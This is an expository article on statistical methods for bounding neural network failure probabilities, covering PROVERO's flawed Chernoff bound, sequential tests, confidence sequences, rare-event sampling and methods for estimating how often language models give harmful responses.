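Baluta and colleagues ran PROVERO on 38 image classifiers, 33 trained on handwritten digits and 5 on ImageNet photographs. A failure was a slightly altered image that the network classified differently from the original. They compared PROVERO with ERAN, which they considered the most scalable yes-or-no verifier of the time. ERAN timed out on all five ImageNet networks, and on the digit networks it was inconclusive for more than half of the images once the allowed change exceeded 0.05. PROVERO finished within its limits of 600 seconds per digit image and 2,000 seconds per photograph, and gave a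 definite answer in over 95% of cases. ERAN's task was to prove that no failing input exists, so the comparison mostly shows how much easier PROVERO's statistical problem is.

They also used the tool to find the largest alteration for which it returned "yes" at a threshold of 0.001. Across the networks, the size of this alteration had an average correlation of about 0.85 with the size of the smallest alteration two standard attacks needed to fool the network.

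On the digit networks, with θ = 0.0001 and η = 0.001, PROVERO needed on average 687 times fewer draws than the estimation formula. Its median was 83,121 draws. But a single exact binomial test that returns "yes" for 4 or fewer failures meets the same guarantee with 10,550 draws. When a network is good, PROVERO has to run all its tests before returning "yes", and the last test reuses none of the earlier samples. For a safety analysis, where "yes" is the hoped-for answer, the single test would have needed about one-eighth as many draws.

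### A false "no" too often

The guarantee fails at one of the paper's settings, θ = η = 0.001 with δ = 0.01. The first pair, 0 and 0.001, has a gap no wider than η, so the tool skips it and starts with the pair 0.002 and 1. Here n is 12.96, so this test is allowed an error chance of 0.077%. The formulas give 16.01 draws and a cut-off of 0.054. One failure in 16 draws is 0.0625, which is above the cut-off, so a single failure ends the run with "no".

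If p is exactly 0.001, the tool should answer "no" at most 1% of the time. The probability of at least one failure in 16 draws is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, about 1.6%, or 1.7% if the tool rounds up to 17 draws. False "no" answers from later tests raise the total to about 2%.

The mistake is in the Chernoff bound. The paper states that the share of failures exceeds its mean μ by η or more with probability at most exp(−Nη²/(3μ)), for any η between 0 and 1. This form of the bound holds only when η is no larger than μ. In the first test, μ is 0.002 and η is 0.052, about 26 times as large. At p = 0.002, the test's true error probability is 3.2%, not 0.077%.

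The paper's appendix covers only the number of samples, and the project page, *Sampling-based Quantitative Verfication for DNNs*, links to the code without mentioning a correction. The experiments on the digit networks seem to have used the algorithm as printed. A run at θ = 0.0001 and η = 0.001 that goes through every test, rounding up the number of draws in each, takes exactly 83,121 draws, which is the reported median. The flaw does no harm at that setting, because a network with p = 0.0001 gets a false "no" only about 0.5% of the time. The ImageNet figures are harder to explain, because the paper reports averages of around 650,000 draws at θ = η = 0.001, while the printed algorithm stops after about 177,000 at most.

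The error may make the tool reject some good networks too often, but it does not weaken the tool's protection against accepting bad ones. A false "yes" requires a share of failures well below the mean, and the paper's bound for that direction is correct because a share cannot fall below its mean by more than the mean itself.

Using exact binomial probabilities fixes the test without extra draws. If p is 0.002, the probability of two or more failures in 16 draws is 0.047%, which is within the allowed 0.077%. The first test should therefore return "no" only if there are at least two failures. The same calculation raises the required number of failures by one in each of the next three tests.

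### A test that uses every draw

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a more economical method in the 1940s, the sequential probability ratio test. After n draws with x failures, the analyst computes

R = ((θ + η)/θ)^x × ((1 − θ − η)/(1 − θ))^(n − x),

which compares how probable the data are if p is θ + η with how probable they are if p is θ. In a slightly strict version, the analyst answers "no" as soon as R reaches 1/δ, answers "yes" as soon as it falls to δ, and otherwise makes another draw.

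Checking R after every draw doesn't weaken the guarantee. If p is θ, the next draw multiplies R on average by

θ × (θ + η)/θ + (1 − θ) × (1 − θ − η)/(1 − θ) = 1.

R therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and plays a fair game. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the gambler ever has 1/δ or more is at most δ, and this bound covers all the checks together. If p is below θ, the game is unfavourable to the gambler, so a false "no" is even less likely. The same argument applied to 1/R limits the chance of a false "yes".

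For θ = 0.1, η = 0.001, δ = 0.01 and p = 0.3, this test takes about 2,100 draws on average, about half the 4,246 that PROVERO takes. For θ = 0.0001 and η = 0.001, it answers "yes" after 4,603 draws without a failure. Each failure multiplies R by 11, which takes about 2,400 passes to cancel. The test is slowest when p lies between the two thresholds. In the first example, it needs about 1.9 million draws on average when p is near 0.1005, nearly as many as the fixed test.

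Budde and colleagues call the range in which either answer is acceptable the test's indifference region, and they count the test as sound only if that region is treated as part of the permitted error. The test also gives only a decision about one threshold, so anyone who later wants to test a different threshold or find an interval for p has to do another calculation.

### Why an ordinary interval fails under repeated checks

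An ordinary confidence interval is not guaranteed to keep its stated confidence level if an engineer recomputes it as results come in and stops when it looks good enough. Suppose the requirement is p < 0.001 at 95% confidence. The engineer plans 2,995 draws, which is enough if none fail. One fails, so the engineer continues to about 4,740 draws, where the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound is below 0.001 if there has been only one failure. If there have been more, the engineer continues to about 6,290 draws, where two failures are allowed, and then to about 7,750, where three are.

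Each of these tests, planned alone, would pass a network with p = 0.001 about 5% of the time. Used in turn, they give the network four chances:

| Draws so far | Failures allowed | Chance that the network has passed by now |
|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 4,740 | 1 | 7.6% |
| 6,290 | 2 | 9.4% |
| 7,750 | 3 | 10.8% |

Someone who can keep sampling indefinitely can choose when to stop so that the final interval misses the true value with probability one, even though each interval is valid at its own sample size. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) shows this using the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far a running average strays from the true value. Measured in standard errors, the deviation exceeds any fixed multiple again and again, however long the sampling goes on.

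Stopping when the interval is narrow enough can also push coverage below the nominal level, even though this rule doesn't involve a threshold. For a given number of samples, a Clopper-Pearson interval is narrowest when the share of failures is near 0 or 1. Sampling therefore tends to stop early when unusually few failures have occurred, before later draws can correct the estimate. Budde and colleagues calculated that, with a 90% confidence level and a half-width of 0.05, coverage drops below 90% for some values of p.

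UPPAAL uses this stopping rule. Its documentation says the interval should miss the true probability at a rate no higher than the stated α, but the procedure does not guarantee this.

### Statistical model checking

UPPAAL is a tool for statistical model checking, which estimates the probability that a system has some property by simulating random runs of a model of it. Each run has the property or lacks it, so the statistics are the same as for a neural network on random inputs. Budde and colleagues call a procedure sound if its coverage is at least the stated level for every p. In neural network verification, where "sound" has a stricter meaning, such a procedure would be called probably sound. They surveyed the default methods of the field's statistical model checking tools. Of eight tools that accept a fixed number of runs, five used a sound method for probabilities. Of ten that set the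 number automatically to reach a given precision, only two did, and both used the Hoeffding formula, which requires more runs than necessary.

In one example, where a rare outcome with a very high value determines the average, the textbook 95% interval from 500 runs contained the true average only about 39% of the time. Most sets of 500 runs did not include the rare outcome, and nothing in the resulting intervals showed that it was missing.

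For estimating probabilities, Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval, with the number of runs computed beforehand for the worst case, in which half the runs fail. A half-width of 0.01 at 95% confidence then requires 9,701 runs, compared with 18,445 under Hoeffding's formula. They built this method into their tool, MODES.

The worst case is a poor guide when failures are rare, so a second method uses part of the permitted error to find a rough interval for p. It then uses the rest to calculate how many more runs are necessary if p is the least favourable value in that interval. A third method keeps the check after every run but lowers the error allowed at each check until the total is within the permitted error. This calculation becomes very hard at sample sizes of only 100 to 1,000.

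Kueffner and colleagues found the same fault in work on Markov decision processes, models in which a controller chooses actions and chance determines what follows. The usual algorithm samples the system, computes intervals for the unknown probabilities, derives bounds on the result, and repeats these steps if the bounds are too wide. Most earlier papers applied the whole permitted error probability to every round, which invalidates their proofs of correctness. The one exception the researchers name divided that probability among the rounds, as PROVERO divides it among its tests.

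### Confidence sequences

Kueffner and colleagues replaced the ordinary intervals with confidence sequences. A confidence sequence provides an interval I_t after every draw t, such that

P(p is in I_t for every t) ≥ 1 − α.

An ordinary interval gives a weaker guarantee, that P(p is in I_t) ≥ 1 − α for each t separately. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) identifies the key difference as the placement of "for every t" inside the probability, so that a confidence sequence guarantees P(p is in I_t for every t) ≥ 1 − α. If all the intervals contain p, so does the one at which the analyst stops, whatever the reason for stopping.

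One way to build such a sequence is to divide α among the checks. Checking after every draw would leave each check with a tiny share, so Voráček updates the interval only when the number of draws reaches a power of two. The check at 2^k draws gets α/(k(k + 1)), so the shares are α/2, α/6, α/12 and so on, which add up to α. The 13th check, at 8,192 draws, gets α/182. If no draw has failed by then, the one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.100%, compared with 0.037% for an ordinary bound.

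Voráček's other construction extends the gambling argument to all values of p at once. For each candidate p, imagine a game that pays 1/p times the stake on a failure and 1/(1 − p) times the stake on a pass. Before each draw, the gambler bets a fraction q of the money on failure and the rest on a pass, where

q = (failures so far + 1/2) / (draws so far + 1).

If the candidate is the true p, the game is fair, and by Ville's inequality the gambler's money reaches 1/α with probability at most α. The interval contains every candidate against which the gambler's money has not yet reached 1/α. The bets don't depend on the candidate, so a computer can process the draws just once and then find the two ends of the interval by binary search.

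The freedom to stop at any time makes the interval wider. After 10,000 draws without a failure, the 95% interval from the betting method has an upper limit of 0.082%, while the ordinary two-sided interval has an upper limit of 0.037%. Showing that p is below 0.001 takes about 8,060 draws without a failure with the betting method and 2,995 with a fixed plan. An engineer who is confident of seeing no failures, and who will accept the result if a failure does occur, should use the fixed plan.

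Confidence sequences save the most draws when the answer is clear early. Voráček tested them on certifying image classifiers, which involves deciding whether the probability of one answer under random noise is above a threshold. The usual practice is to take 100,000 draws per image, with an error chance of 0.001. The betting method needed 531 to 2,169 draws on average, depending on the threshold, and the method with doubling sample sizes needed 635 to 2,670. An earlier adaptive method, which divided the error chance evenly among four preset sample sizes, needed 1,976 to 4,623.

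In the experiments of Kueffner and colleagues, the new tool needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best tool, despite using stricter statistics. Part of that gain comes from other changes to the algorithm. But confidence sequences also waste fewer samples than the older approach, which treats estimates from successive rounds as unrelated even though they share most of their data.

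To test whether p is below θ with a confidence sequence, the engineer stops and answers "yes" when the interval's upper end falls below θ, or "no" when its lower end rises above θ. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) proves the corresponding result for declaring a probability practically zero or practically one. A false declaration happens only if the sequence excludes p at some point, so its probability is at most α. The test needs no tolerance η, and a "yes" means p < θ rather than p ≤ θ + η. However, the number of draws has no upper limit. If p equals θ, then with probability at least 1 − α every interval contains θ and the test never ends. In practice, the money or computing time runs out. *Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained Conformal Model Selection* (2026), which applies the same kind of guarantee to choosing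 among prediction methods, lists an exhausted computing budget among the permitted reasons to stop. The engineer can then report the last interval at its full confidence level and answer "unknown" if it still contains θ.

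## Intervals for very rare failures

The relative error of an estimate is its standard deviation divided by p. For plain sampling with n draws, this is about 1/√(np) when p is small. If p is 10⁻⁹, a relative error of 10% requires 100 billion draws.

Webb and colleagues encountered this limit with a small network that classifies pairs of car trajectories as colliding or not. The benchmark has 500 specifications, and 172 of them have a failing input. For 8 of these, a run of 10 billion random inputs produced no failure. Each run took about three minutes, and would take almost six years on a network a million times slower.

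Other fields have long faced this problem, and their two main methods for handling it are importance sampling and multilevel splitting. In *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting*, Bréhier, Goudenège and Tudela (2018) date both to the 1950s. Both methods concentrate the draws near failures and then correct the estimate to account for this. The resulting intervals can be very narrow, but they rest on assumptions that plain sampling does not need.

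### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the analyst draws inputs from a proposal distribution q under which failures are common, and gives each draw a weight that undoes the change. If d(x) is the density of the input distribution D, the estimator is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ F(xᵢ) w(xᵢ), with w(x) = d(x)/q(x) and each xᵢ drawn from q.

An input that q produces a thousand times as often as D does gets a weight of 1/1000. In the average over q, q(x) cancels and leaves the integral of F(x) d(x), which is p. This works only if q can produce every failing input that D can.

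If the constant in the toy network is 0.0002 instead of 0.2, the failure triangle has two sides of length 0.0002, and p is 2 × 10⁻⁸. An analyst can draw uniformly from the square where both coordinates are between 0 and 0.0002, instead of from the unit square. The density there is 25 million times higher, so every draw has a weight of 4 × 10⁻⁸, and on average half of the draws fail. If 500 of 1,000 draws fail, the estimate is 2 × 10⁻⁸. Multiplying the ends of the Clopper-Pearson interval by the weight gives an interval from 1.87 × 10⁻⁸ to 2.13 × 10⁻⁸. Plain sampling would need about 50 billion draws to give an interval this narrow.

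The weights usually vary, so the analyst computes the standard deviation s of the n weighted values and reports p̂ ± 1.96 s/√n. This interval relies on the normal approximation, which is poor when a few large weights dominate the sum. An analyst who can prove an upper limit on the weights can use Hoeffding's inequality instead, but the resulting interval's width grows with that limit. Without such a limit, the normal-approximation interval has no guaranteed coverage.

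The ideal proposal would draw only failing inputs, in proportion to their density under D. Every weight would then equal p, and a single draw would give the exact answer. But building that proposal requires knowing the failure region already. With many input dimensions, even a decent approximation is hard to find, because the weight is a product over all of them. If the density ratio is off by 1% per pixel in the same direction, the errors multiply to a factor of about 2,400 over the 784 pixels of a small image. Webb and colleagues ruled out importance sampling for their image classifiers because it scales poorly in this way.

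### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting needs no proposal distribution, only a score s(x) that measures how close an input comes to failing. For an image classifier, the score can be the network's highest output for a wrong answer minus its output for the right one, so that the network fails when s(x) is at least 0. The analyst chooses rising levels L₁, L₂, …, the last of which is 0, and writes p as a product of conditional probabilities:

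p = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_{K−1}).

A probability of 10⁻⁹ is the product of nine factors of 0.1, and an event with a probability of 0.1 is easy to observe. In the toy network with p = 2 × 10⁻⁸, a tenth of all inputs have a sum x1 + x2 below 0.447, and a tenth of those have a sum below 0.141. After seven such steps, the sum is below 0.000447, and a fifth of the remaining inputs fail. The product is 10⁻⁷ × 0.2 = 2 × 10⁻⁸, which equals p.

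Webb and colleagues adapted to neural networks a version of the method that sets the levels as it goes along:

1. Draw N inputs from D and compute their scores.
2. Set the next level so that a tenth of the scores lie at or above it, or set it to 0 if that is lower. Multiply the running estimate by the share of inputs at or above the level.
3. Discard the inputs below the level and copy the others at random until there are N again.
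4. Move each copy by a series of random steps, using an acceptance rule that rejects any step below the level and otherwise preserves the distribution D.
5. Go back to step 2 unless the level has reached 0.

If the network never fails, the level never reaches 0. The researchers therefore stop the loop and return an estimate of zero once the running product falls below a chosen minimum.

On the collision network, with 10,000 inputs and 1,000 random steps per copy, the method found failures for all 172 specifications that have them, typically in about three seconds each. Its estimates agreed with plain sampling wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to work. The researchers also tested an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, where one estimate took five to fifteen minutes. Their error bars extend three standard errors on either side, computed from 30 repeat runs.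 These bars show how much the estimates vary, but they don't guarantee that the estimates centre on p.

### The interval for an ideal run

Guyader, Hengartner and Matzner-Løber (2011), in *Simulation and Estimation of Extreme Quantiles and Extreme Probabilities*, derived an interval for a simpler variant. They wanted to estimate how often a detector finds a digital watermark in a file that has none, a probability that manufacturers put at about 10⁻¹². Their algorithm removes only the lowest-scoring input at each step, takes its score as the new level, and replaces it with a fresh draw from the part of D above that level. Each replacement multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/N. If it takes M replacements to bring every input into the failure region, the estimate is

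p̂ = (1 − 1/N)^M.

The number M has a simple distribution. For each input, let E be −ln of the probability that a random input scores higher. When the input is itself random, this probability is uniform between 0 and 1, so E is exponentially distributed with mean 1. Failures are the inputs for which E is at least −ln p, which is 20.7 for p = 10⁻⁹.

The lowest of N independent exponential values with mean 1 averages 1/N. The exponential distribution is also memoryless, so values above a given level exceed it by amounts that are again exponential with mean 1. After each replacement, the values of the N inputs are therefore distributed above the new level as they were above 0 at the start. The level rises in independent exponential steps that average 1/N, so the number of steps that fit into a distance of −ln p follows a Poisson distribution with mean and variance −N ln p.

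Because ln(1 − 1/N) is close to −1/N, ln p̂ is close to −M/N. Its mean is therefore about ln p and its standard deviation about √(−ln p / N). The Poisson distribution is nearly normal when its mean is large, so an approximate 95% interval for p runs

from p̂ / exp(1.96 √(−ln p̂ / N)) to p̂ × exp(1.96 √(−ln p̂ / N)).

With p̂ = 10⁻⁹ and N = 1,000, the square root is 0.144 and the factor is exp(0.282), or 1.33. The interval is from 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.33 × 10⁻⁹. The run takes about 20,700 replacements on average. If each replacement takes 50 random steps, the run needs about a million evaluations of the network. Plain sampling would need 48 billion draws for the same relative error.

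The rarity of the failure hardly affects the interval's width. At p̂ = 10⁻¹⁸, the factor is still only 1.49. The method has little benefit for more common failures, because its extra steps take more computation than they save. In one example, Guyader and colleagues calculate that their algorithm beats plain sampling only when p is below 10⁻⁴.

Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, applied the same Poisson result to neural networks, but to test the failure probability against a threshold rather than to compute an interval. They run the algorithm for at most m replacements and certify the network if some input still has not reached the failure region. They choose m so that a network whose failure probability is at or above the threshold passes with probability at most α. For a threshold of 10⁻¹⁰ and α = 1%, keeping two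 inputs and making 64 replacements is enough. Plain sampling would need 46 billion draws without a failure to support the same conclusion. An interval computed from two inputs would be too wide to be useful, extending by a factor of nearly 800 in each direction at p = 10⁻¹⁰.

Their test on ResNet50, a large image classifier, used an average of 1,537 network evaluations per image for a threshold of 10⁻¹⁵ and the smallest of three noise levels. In *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, Tit, Furon and Rousset later proposed an estimator that also uses the network's gradients, which show the direction in which the score rises.

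### What can go wrong on a real network

The Poisson result assumes that the score has a continuous distribution and that every replacement is an exact, independent draw from the part of D above the current level. Guyader and colleagues call the algorithm "idealized" under the second assumption and acknowledge that exact draws are impossible in general. A practical program copies one of the other inputs and moves it by random steps. After only a few steps, the copy is still close to the original, so the N inputs carry less information than N independent ones, and the spread of the estimate is larger than the formula implies.

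Tit and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the random steps, the ideal distribution is the limit as the number of steps grows. Their proof doesn't show how far a run with 40 steps is from that limit. Bréhier and colleagues prove that the estimate becomes normally distributed as N grows, even if the algorithm replaces several inputs at a time. But they too assume exact draws, and they warn that the speed of convergence is unknown and may depend on p. In *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates*, a review of rare-event methods in engineering, Bousquet (2024) considers guarantees of this kind weak support for certification, because in practice nobody can say when a sample is large enough for them to apply.

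Webb and colleagues saw some of these effects in experiments. Their estimates were noticeably biased for rarer failures when they kept the top quarter or half of the inputs at each level instead of the top tenth. They also needed more random steps to reach similar accuracy on small colour photographs, which have about four times as many input values as their images of handwritten digits. Continuity can fail too, because a network's output may be flat over part of the input space, and a judge that awards only five grades gives many responses the same score.

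More random steps usually reduce the error from correlated copies. They may do nothing about a failure region that the search never enters.

### A case in which half the failures are missing

Suppose a network fails in two separate regions, A and B, each with probability 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so that p is 10⁻⁹. Around A, the score rises gradually over a large part of the input space. Around B, it rises only inside a small pocket that has probability 10⁻⁸ and is surrounded by low-scoring inputs. A run that starts with 1,000 random inputs has one chance in 100,000 of placing any of them in the pocket. Small random steps cannot reach the pocket later, because the algorithm rejects moves to the low-scoring inputs around it.

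All 1,000 inputs therefore end up in A. The estimate is near 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, with a 95% interval from 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The interval is narrow and excludes p. The run looks just like one on a network that fails only in A. Increasing N does not help unless N is large enough for some inputs to reach the pocket. With 100 inputs, the interval would extend to 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ and include p by luck, but with more than about 170 it typically excludes p.

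Importance sampling can go wrong in the same way even if the failure region is in one piece. In the toy network with p = 2 × 10⁻⁸, suppose the analyst draws from a square with sides of 0.0001 instead of 0.0002. This square lies inside the failure triangle and covers half of it. Every draw fails and every weight is 10⁻⁸, so the estimate is 10⁻⁸ with a standard error of zero. The interval is therefore the single point 10⁻⁸, which is half the true value of p.

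A common precaution is to take some of the draws from D itself, so that every failing input can be drawn. If a tenth of the draws come from the unit square, the estimator has the right average again, but only because rare, very large overestimates balance the usual underestimates. With 1,000 draws, only about one run in a million includes a point from the missing half of the triangle. In that run, a single draw with a weight of 10 raises the estimate to 0.01, half a million times too high. Every other run gives an estimate near 10⁻⁸, with an interval of about 2% either side.

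### Diagnostics

Repeating the run with new random numbers can reveal a problem if the results disagree by more than the interval allows, but agreement doesn't rule one out, because every run may have missed the same region. This probably happened when Tit and colleagues tested 225 combinations of network and specification from the ACAS Xu benchmark with a threshold of 10⁻⁵⁰. Their test certified 9 combinations that a complete verifier did not, and its decisions were identical in 10 repeat runs.

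They count the 9 cases as false certifications and attribute them to a threshold that was not low enough, which would mean that the failure regions have probabilities below 10⁻⁵⁰. These networks have five inputs, so a region that small, if about equally wide in every direction, would span only a ten-billionth of each input's range. It seems more likely that the search missed the same regions every time.

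For importance sampling, analysts often compute an effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which drops when a few weights dominate but can be high even when the proposal misses failures. In the toy example with the square that is too small, all 1,000 weights are equal, so the effective sample size is 1,000, the maximum. Another check is whether the weights of all draws, failing or not, average about 1, as they should if the proposal covers everything D can produce. When a tenth of the draws come from the unit square, about 100 of the 1,000 have a weight of 10 and the rest have a weight of almost 0. The average is then about 1, so the run passes this check even though it misses half the failures.

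For splitting, the analyst can increase the number of random steps until the estimate stops changing, as Webb and colleagues did. The analyst can also record which original inputs the final ones descend from. If they all descend from one or two, the run has explored very little. Comparing splitting with plain sampling on an easier version of the specification, where failures are common, can reveal a faulty program or a badly chosen score, but a pocket such as B would make no visible difference at that level.

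A separate search for failures, such as an adversarial attack, is probably the most informative check. If the search finds a failure in a region that none of the sampled inputs reached, the interval does not account for failures in that region. If it finds nothing new, it may have missed the same regions as the sampling.

A counting argument shows why no such check can be conclusive. Suppose we divide the inputs into a billion cells of equal probability, then take a network that never fails and make it fail throughout one randomly chosen cell, so that p is 10⁻⁹. A method that evaluates this network on a million inputs, however it selects them, has at most a one in a thousand chance of testing the altered cell. Otherwise, it gets the same outputs as it would from the perfect network and returns the same interval. So if it normally reports an upper limit below 10⁻⁹ for the perfect network,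 it will normally report an incorrect upper limit for the altered one.

A method that uses only a network's outputs, and whose 95% coverage holds for every network, needs nearly a billion evaluations before it can regularly give an upper limit below 10⁻⁹. Plain sampling needs about three billion. Splitting needs only a million because it assumes, roughly, that the score rises gradually on the way to every failure. That assumption may well be reasonable for a particular network, but the interval provides no evidence for it.

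### Rare harmful responses from language models

Importance sampling suits language models better than it suits image classifiers in one respect, which is that an analyst with access to the model can calculate the weights exactly. A language model computes the probability of each token it produces, and multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole response.

Rico Angell and colleagues used this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* to estimate how often each of five openly available models responds harmfully to 313 harmful queries from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. As a reference, they drew 10,000 responses to every query by plain sampling. When they took only the response built from the most likely token at each step, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the queries. With 10,000 random responses per query, it gave at least one harmful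 response to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

The researchers use a less safe variant of the model under test as their proposal, and from a family of such variants they choose the one that should give the least variable estimates. Estimates from 1,000 proposal responses per query generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. Across all their experiments, which also covered flattery and invented facts, they report that their estimates agreed with plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They say 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of about 10⁻⁴.

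These are point estimates without intervals. The paper's only confidence interval is a footnote example for a plain-sampling estimate of 10⁻³ (10 harmful responses in 10,000). Its upper end is misprinted as 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ and should be 1.8 × 10⁻³.

The agreement is also weaker evidence for the rarest events, because the reference is imprecise there. One harmful response in 10,000 gives a 95% interval from 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴, so a wide range of estimates would be consistent with it. Angell and colleagues also exclude from the comparison every query for which plain sampling found no harmful response. For Olmo-3-7B, that removes about 257 of the 313 queries, the ones for which a rare-event method is most useful. The exclusion also biases the reference upward for the remaining queries. If p is 10⁻⁵, plain sampling finds no harmful response nine times out of ten, and otherwise its estimate is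 at least ten times too high.

Some of the estimates are too small to check by plain sampling. The paper estimates the probability of a harmful response from Phi-4 at 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for one query and 1.5 × 10⁻³ for a paraphrase of it. The researchers confirmed by plain sampling that the paraphrases with the highest estimates often produce harmful responses, but confirming the low figure this way would take hundreds of billions of responses. That figure may be accurate, or it may be too low because the proposal rarely produces the kind of harmful response that the original model would give. The researchers blend the two models so that the proposal can produce every response the original can, but they blend token by token. With equal shares, the weight of a 100-token response could in principle be as high as 2¹⁰⁰, so blending gives no useful limit on the weights.

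A lower confidence bound with guaranteed coverage would have required no extra sampling. The weighted estimate is never negative and averages at most p, even if the proposal misses some failures. By Markov's inequality, the estimate is 20p or more in at most 5% of runs, so one twentieth of it is a 95% lower confidence bound on p, whatever the weights are. For example, an estimate of 10⁻⁴ gives a lower bound of 5 × 10⁻⁶. No similarly simple calculation gives an upper bound, which is what a safety analysis usually needs.

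### From tested prompts to new ones

The same paper also forecasts the worst case among new queries. Let G(τ) be the share of queries whose probability of a harmful response is at most τ. If n new queries come independently from the same distribution, the chance that at least one of them is above τ is

1 − G(τ)ⁿ.

The researchers generated 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries, estimated G from 30% of the paraphrases, and predicted the worst case among the other 70% with good accuracy. But they split the paraphrases at random, so almost every query had versions in both sets. Forecasting is harder for subjects that the test set does not cover.

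A small error in G also grows quickly with n. If none of the roughly 2,300 evaluation queries is above τ, the estimated chance of seeing one among 1,000 new queries is zero. But if the evaluation queries are independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the fraction of queries above τ is 0.13%, so the chance could be as high as 73%.

Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, had already used extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to extrapolate from evaluation queries to the much larger number a model receives after deployment. According to Angell and colleagues, Jones and colleagues found that sampling took too much computation, so they replaced the model's probability of responding harmfully with its probability of producing specific, hand-written responses. Wu and Hilton (2024) estimate how often random inputs lead to one particular output.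 Neither paper gives a bound with guaranteed coverage, and Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, describe both as empirical estimates without theoretical guarantees. They say the same of the importance sampling above.

### A lower bound that is certain

Nazeri and colleagues point out that ordinary sampling from a fixed prompt tends to give a lower limit of zero, because the sample often contains no harmful response. When the probability p of a harmful response is 4 × 10⁻⁷, the first one takes about 2.5 million attempts on average.

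Their alternative uses no random sample. All possible responses to a prompt form a tree, in which each branch adds a token and has a known probability. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities along its path, and p is the sum over all harmful responses. The full tree is far too large to search, but every term in the sum is positive, so the harmful responses found so far already give a lower bound:

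p ≥ P(y₁) + P(y₂) + … + P(y_k), for any different harmful responses y₁, …, y_k.

For example, if a search finds two harmful responses with probabilities of 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 1 × 10⁻⁷, then p is at least 4 × 10⁻⁷. The researchers speed up the search with a heuristic that favours likely branches where the model's internal activity resembles its activity during harmful responses. The bound is lower if the heuristic is poor, but it is still valid. The search can stop at any time without a correction for repeated checks, because finding more harmful responses only raises the bound.

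They allowed each method 1,000 generated tokens per experiment. Plain sampling found no harmful response in any of the experiments in their table, which covers their four prompts. These experiments used a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged, and drew each token from the ten most likely.

| Model and subject of the prompt | Plain sampling, 95% interval | Proved lower bound |
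|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, explosives | 0 to 0.264 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, explosives | 0 to 0.052 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, computer intrusion | 0 to 0.092 | 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, robbery | 0 to 0.102 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |

The upper limits are high because 1,000 tokens are enough for very few responses. A limit of 0.264 corresponds to only 12 responses, and a limit of 0.052 to about 69. With 10,000 responses and no failures, the upper limit would be 0.00037, though the lower limit would still be zero. The comparison therefore makes plain sampling look worse than it would in a realistic test.

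The highest lower bound in any setting was 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, for the robbery prompt at a temperature of 0.4. That is about 70 times the bound for the same prompt at 1.0, but this doesn't show that the model is more dangerous at the lower temperature, because the search may have found a larger share of the harmful responses there. For Phi-4, the proved lower bound and the statistical upper limit are 13 orders of magnitude apart, and p could be anywhere between them.

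The method stops exploring a branch as soon as the judge classifies the partial response as harmful, and adds the probability of the whole branch to the bound. This is valid if nothing that follows can make the response acceptable. In three of the experiments the judge is a list of forbidden words, so the condition holds, although the list also flags warnings that mention those words. If the judge evaluates complete responses, a later sentence might change the verdict, and the sum could then exceed p. Counting only finished responses avoids this problem but gives a smaller bound.

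If a proved lower bound on p is above the threshold, it proves that the model fails the safety requirement, and the search has produced the failing responses as evidence. No lower bound can prove that the model meets the requirement. To prove that, an analyst could add up the probabilities of acceptable responses instead, since p is at most 1 minus that sum. But for a threshold of one in a million, the acceptable responses found would have to account for at least 99.9999% of the total probability.

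## Bounds computed from the network itself

The lower bound on harmful responses at the end of the previous section is certain because it adds up probabilities that the model computes. For a network with a few numerical inputs, an analyst can similarly compute lower and upper bounds on p that are certain. The method divides the input region into cells, proves that some cells contain only failures and that others contain none, and adds up the probabilities of each kind under the input distribution. The total for the cells with only failures is the lower bound, and one minus the total for the cells with no failures is the upper bound.

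Bound propagation can prove that a property holds for every input in a cell, which testing individual inputs cannot do because a cell contains infinitely many. It computes a range for the network's output from ranges for its inputs, one layer at a time.

### Ranges through a ReLU layer

Many networks use the ReLU function, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Take a network with two inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

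z1 = x1 − x2 and z2 = x2 − x1,

y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2).

The output y is the distance between the two inputs, so it always lies between 0 and 1.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest form of bound propagation, works with the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Here z1 ranges from 0 − 1 = −1 to 1 − 0 = 1, and so does z2. ReLU never decreases as z grows, so applying it to the two ends gives each hidden neuron's output range, 0 to 1. Adding the two ranges puts y between 0 and 2.

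That range is valid but twice as wide as it should be. The first neuron outputs 1 only when x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, and the second only when x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, so they cannot both output 1 at once. This constraint is missing from the two separate ranges.

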